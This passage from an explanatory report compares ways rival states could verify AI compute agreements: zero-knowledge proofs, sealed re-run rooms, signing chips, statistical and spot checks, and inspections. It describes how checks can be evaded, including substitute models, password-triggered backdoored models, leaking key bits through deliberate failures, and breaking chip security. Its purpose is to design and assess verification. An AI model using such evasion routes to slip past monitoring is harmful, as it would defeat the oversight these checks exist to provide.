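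Proofs contain more data than commitments. About 12,000 proofs of FlashProve's size would take up as much space as the 232 gigabytes of weights they concern, so the size of the proofs alone wouldn't prevent the weights from leaking. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim zero knowledge only against rivals with limited computing power, so a future discovery could in principle expose something in an old proof. An error in the proving program could do the same. A state that publishes only commitments and delays its proofs gives its rival less to analyse in the meantime.

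The archive is a greater risk because it contains the weights themselves. If the laboratory sends encrypted copies to another site, a rival may intercept them and keep them until it can decrypt them. An elliptic-curve key exchange would be a weak point even if the files were strongly encrypted. The laboratory should use quantum-resistant methods from the beginning or carry the keys by hand.

If the rival and the prover both have unlimited computing power, no commitment can both hide a file from the rival and stop the prover from passing off a different file as the original. If only one file fits the commitment, the rival can find it by trying every possibility. If several files fit, the prover can find another one and open the commitment falsely. Many files fit a Pedersen commitment, so it is a poor choice for a proof that a state plans to make in 20 years, when the state may have enough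 computing power to find a second file.

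## How do zero-knowledge proofs compare with other ways of checking a rival?

Most alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs take far less computing. FlashProve needs about 2.6 hours on one H100 to prove 1,000 short requests, while re-running them would take about two minutes, based on the 70- to 95-fold overhead that Pogorelec reports. But these alternatives require the two states to trust something else, such as a sealed room, a chip maker or a third party.

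| Method | Extra computing | What a rival might learn | What the states have to trust | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | 70 to 95 times the original work, for each reply proved | The text, unless the proof hides it | The proof software | Working prototype |
| Re-running samples in a sealed room | About as much as the original work, for each sample | The weights, if the room leaks | Guards, cables and their own computers | Draft design |
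| Chips that sign a record of their work | 5 to 113 percent in tests on small networks | The weights, if someone breaks the chip | The chip maker | On sale, but too easy to attack |
| Statistical checks of replies | About one forward pass per reply | The verifier needs the weights | Whoever holds the weights | Prototypes |
| Opening a few values from the computation | Milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model | Some weights and activations | That the cheater uses a simple method | Research prototype |
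| Re-running disputed work | A complete re-run by the objector | The objector needs the weights and data | At least one honest objector | Research |
| Inspections, chip tracking and intelligence | None | Whatever inspectors and informants see | Inspectors and informants | Partly available now |

### Re-running samples in a sealed room

A sealed room is the closest substitute for a zero-knowledge spot check, because in both cases the laboratory commits to its records before the verifier picks random samples. Cankaya would put the room inside the laboratory's own data centre, cut off from all networks except a few controlled links. An audit would work like this:

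1. Network taps send the verifier hashes of the data centre's traffic, and the laboratory keeps the traffic itself.
2. The verifier picks some of the hashes. The laboratory sends the matching data into the room, along with everything needed to repeat the work.
3. Three separate sets of computers repeat it and check it against the rules. The laboratory's state trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
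4. If all three agree, a very short verdict leaves the room, and both states see it.

Each state relies only on its own computers, but even those need fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to check for every hidden flaw. Cankaya would therefore use a simple, secure computer to control the AI chips. This computer gives the chips the inputs but not the laboratory's claimed result, then compares their output with that result. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match because it doesn't have the claimed result.

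Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. States should be able to install it within weeks or months, using existing parts. The room might need only three server racks, though checking training would probably take more. Even 128 H100s would need over eight days to repeat 1,000 steps of a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's. The design is still a working draft, which Cankaya published to attract criticism.

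The main risk is to secrecy, because the verifier's programmable computers handle the laboratory's weights and data. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A computer can be programmed to leak one bit by failing, which stops the verdict from leaving the room, and 128 such failures would be enough to leak an encryption key. The two states would have to agree on how many failures would trigger an investigation. With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights never enter a computer that the rival built.

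A sealed room is better than a zero-knowledge proof for rules that are hard to write as equations. According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to catch is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. Inside the room, another AI model could classify the sampled texts by purpose, and the states could re-examine old samples with better software. A laboratory could prove such a classification in zero knowledge, but it would have to prove the classifying model's forward pass over every text.

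### Chips that sign a record of their work

An AI chip with suitable security features can sign a certificate that identifies the code, data and model behind a result. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* cites running times of 1.05 to 2.13 times normal for this method, but the figures come from AlexNet and VGG-16, image networks from 2012 and 2014 that are far smaller than current language models.

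Such chips could do two things that a zero-knowledge proof can't. If a chip starts only approved software, that software can record every job, so the state can't leave one out. Baker and colleagues also describe chips that block forbidden work or slow down unless they regularly receive a licence, which would make hidden chips much less useful. But a rival that issued the licences could cripple the other side's data centres, so the states might require several parties to approve any such step.

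The certificates are worthless if someone can extract the signing key or change the software unnoticed. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. A state trying to break the chips in its own data centres would have far more money than a student, and could take the chips apart. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

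The protected modes of current chips also generally aren't practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers.

A new chip designed for verification might be more secure, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would take six to ten years to specify, manufacture, certify and install. They also object that a handful of companies own the relevant designs, and that no international agreement should depend on one company's supply chain. An open design would avoid that dependence but take even longer, because countries would first have to agree on it. They expect a prototype of their own zero-knowledge system within three years. Both timetables are forecasts by researchers who favour the zero-knowledge system, which may also need special chips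 at first. For early users, they suggest replacing the auditor's taps with network cards that sign their own records, though they accept that this gives weaker protection against tampering by suppliers.

Cankaya doubts that rivals will ever agree on a complex chip they both trust. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

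### Statistical checks of outputs

A verifier with a copy of the model can check a reply without repeating the original calculation exactly. It runs the finished text through its copy and checks whether the copy would have produced the same tokens, allowing for small rounding differences. Suppose an honest provider's reply differs from the copy's output at 2 percent of positions, while a substitute model's reply differs at 10 percent. In 1,000 tokens, the verifier would expect about 20 differences from an honest provider and 100 from a dishonest one. If the differences are independent, that gap is far too large to be chance. A substitute that behaved differently only after a secret password would be much harder to detect.

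This statistical check suits customers who rent an open model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) considers a hosting company that secretly swaps an expensive model for a cheaper one, and proposes checking the company with methods developed for private inference, which have less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs. A rival's model is usually secret, so the verifier would have to make the comparison in a sealed room. A statistical check would reduce the need for identical hardware and settings, but the laboratory would still have to let its weights into the room.

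*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes similar checks for training, which rely on a language model temporarily predicting a text unusually well after training on it. For example, a verifier could test whether the weights saved at step 5,000 predict the texts from the preceding steps better than texts that the laboratory says it used later. The evidence is only probabilistic, and the verifier again needs the weights and the texts.

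### Opening one path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a few random values from the computation instead of proving all of it:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. After each reply, it also commits to all the activations from that forward pass.
2. The verifier picks a random number in the final layer. The provider opens it, together with the earlier activations it depends on and the weights that connect them.
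3. The verifier recalculates the number, picks one of those earlier activations at random, and repeats the check until it reaches the input.

The researchers first considered checking single activations from anywhere in the network. This worked badly because when a provider uses a different model, the inconsistencies typically appear only in the late layers. A path through the network always includes the final layer, and it ends at the input, which the provider can't change.

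The provider does very little extra work. Anchuri and colleagues report 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof, which is about 67,000 times as long. Newer proof systems have narrowed the gap. FlashProve processed 43 times as many tokens per second as zkLLM, but even a proof generated 43 times as fast as zkLLM's would take about 1,500 times as long as the commitment.

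The guarantee is much weaker than that of a zero-knowledge proof. Anchuri and colleagues show that the method catches a substitute model if models with very different outputs also have very different activations and the random test can find those differences. In their experiments, it caught every model that behaved very differently from the declared one, and several attempts to forge the activations failed. But a provider could also run the declared model and falsify only part of the result, which would leave most paths consistent. For language models, the researchers say that some alterations of this kind would be very unlikely to be detected, and they leave protection against arbitrary cheating as an open problem.

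Enough audits would probably still catch a company that cheats constantly, but a state may need to cheat only once and can employ experts to look for alterations the test misses.

The method also reveals part of the model. Each proof is several megabytes and includes weights and activations that anyone can read. The model's 7 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so if every proof revealed one megabyte of randomly chosen weights, 14,000 audits would reveal about 63 percent of the model. The provider could hide these values by proving the path checks in zero knowledge, which Anchuri and colleagues expect would still be much faster than a full proof. The method would then resemble the spot checks Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for training, and would share their weakness against small alterations.

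### Accepting a result unless someone objects

An optimistic scheme accepts a result unless someone repeats the work and gets a different answer. If that happens, the two sides search for the first step where their results differ. In a training run of a million steps, they would start by comparing hashes of the weights at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later, so they compare step 750,000 next. Otherwise, they compare step 250,000. After about 20 comparisons they find the first disputed step, and a referee needs to repeat only that one. Anchuri and colleagues use the same kind of search when two servers disagree about a model's reply, assuming that at least one server is honest.

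This saves a lot of work for the referee but not for the objector. For a $100 million run, the referee might spend $100 checking one step, while the objector has to spend about $100 million to discover the disagreement. *Training Witnesses* argues that a useful method has to move the cost away from the verifier, because otherwise verification is little more than repeating the training.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that the difficulties of optimistic schemes are worse for training than for inference, and leaves open which scheme would suit training. One difficulty is rounding. Two chips can round the same calculation differently, so the search for the step where two results diverge may end at a difference caused by the hardware rather than by cheating.

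The larger problem between rivals is that the objector needs the weights and the data, which the inspected state won't give to anyone with a strong reason to object. Schemes such as *OVIG* therefore suit models and datasets that are already public. Two states could put the objector in a sealed room, but they could then re-run random samples there instead, with a small fraction of the computation.

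### Inspectors, serial numbers and informants

Proofs and re-runs cover only declared compute, so the states also need ways to find hidden chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Zero-knowledge proofs could help a state prove what its declared chips did, though they aren't one of the six layers.

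Chip tracking needs few inspections if the records are complete. Suppose a state buys a million AI chips and secretly diverts 16,384, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Inspectors who have every serial number and ask to see 279 randomly chosen chips would have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. The serial numbers have to be hard to copy, or the state could show inspectors counterfeit chips in place of the missing ones. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, including the state's own, and locate chips sold before the agreement began.

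Physical sensors can reveal undeclared work in a declared data centre. If the declared jobs should need 80 megawatts but the AI chips draw 100, the state would have to explain the difference. Such measurements can miss small jobs, and the verifier has to know how much power each job should take. But they reveal less about the work than network traffic would, which *AViD Workshop 2026* describes as an advantage for verification between countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that one sensor per server rack might be enough if the states can accept larger errors.

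Large-scale violations usually involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. An agreement could give such employees regular private meetings with inspectors, so that they could report a violation without their government knowing who had spoken. A state could respond by using only a small, closely watched group, and this will become easier as AI takes over more of the research.

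Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the rival's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations through their work. But their evidence is hard for other countries to check, because intelligence agencies rarely want to reveal their sources.

Baker and colleagues recommend combining checks that fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation would together catch it 87.5 percent of the time. Checks that depend on people could start with relatively little preparation, but the researchers expect that a determined state could get round checks based on chips, taps and sensors until substantial further research is done.

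### Why researchers disagree about zero-knowledge proofs

Researchers whose verification plans leave out zero-knowledge proofs mostly object that proving training takes too much computation. In 2023, Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters, and relied on a trusted cluster instead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 because of an estimated 500,000-fold overhead and because the proof would reveal the model's architecture. *Training Witnesses* repeated the objection about overhead in September 2026.

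Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree that these criticisms apply to earlier systems, which prove every operation of a whole-number version of the model. They think checking random parts of the chip's actual arithmetic would avoid both problems. So far their proposal is a design with estimates of its overhead, while the critics base their argument on systems that people have built and timed.

Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option that could replace the sealed room if they become good enough. Both options use the same network taps, commitments and random samples, so states could begin with sealed rooms and later switch to proofs without rebuilding the system that collects the evidence.

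Anthropic makes the narrower case that proofs of inference could be one of several tools for verifying limits on the pace of AI development, and says they could also be used in consumer products and internal security. How much they could contribute depends on the kind of limit. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification, which could support a pause on all training, from training verification, which would let some training continue under agreed limits. During a pause, a state has to show that its chips only run approved models, and proofs of inference or sampled re-runs could help with that. Verifying limits on training requires evidence about the training itself, which is harder to produce. Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but doesn't argue for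 going straight to training verification.

Without working tools of either kind, the states might have to switch off their data centres. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause agreed today would probably mean doing this, with inspectors and satellites checking that the data centres stay off. Technical verification would let them reopen, which would make an agreement less costly and therefore more likely.

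### When a proof is worth its price

The case for a zero-knowledge proof is strongest when neither state will give the other's computers access to its weights and the two can't agree on a chip supplier. How much computation the proof takes depends mainly on whether the claim is about inference or training.

Auditing a model's replies with zero-knowledge proofs is already cheap. At $2 per chip-hour, proving 1,000 short requests with FlashProve costs about $5, almost certainly less than building and guarding a sealed room. The states would still have to accept FlashProve's limits on text length and its use of a whole-number version of the model.

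For training, however, re-running 1,000 steps on three sets of computers would cost about $300,000, at $100 per step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that spot-check proofs of 1,000 steps would cost up to $14 million, and these would cover only a sample of each step's calculations. If a theft of the weights would cost the laboratory the $100 million it spent on training, proofs at that price would be worth the extra $13.7 million only if the sealed room had more than about a 14 percent chance of leaking the weights. A state should be willing to pay more to keep the weights out of the room when the model is more valuable. If the government valued them at $10 billion, a leak risk of about 0.14 percent would be enough to justify the extra cost.

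The advantage of a zkSNARK over a sealed room grows with the number of countries in the agreement. A sealed room gives direct assurance only to the states with their own computers inside, and every additional set of computers is another possible leak. Every member can check a zkSNARK on its own machines, without placing any in the room. In an agreement between two states, this advantage may not justify the cost of producing the proof, but with 30 members, a proof could spare the laboratory from admitting 29 sets of foreign computers.
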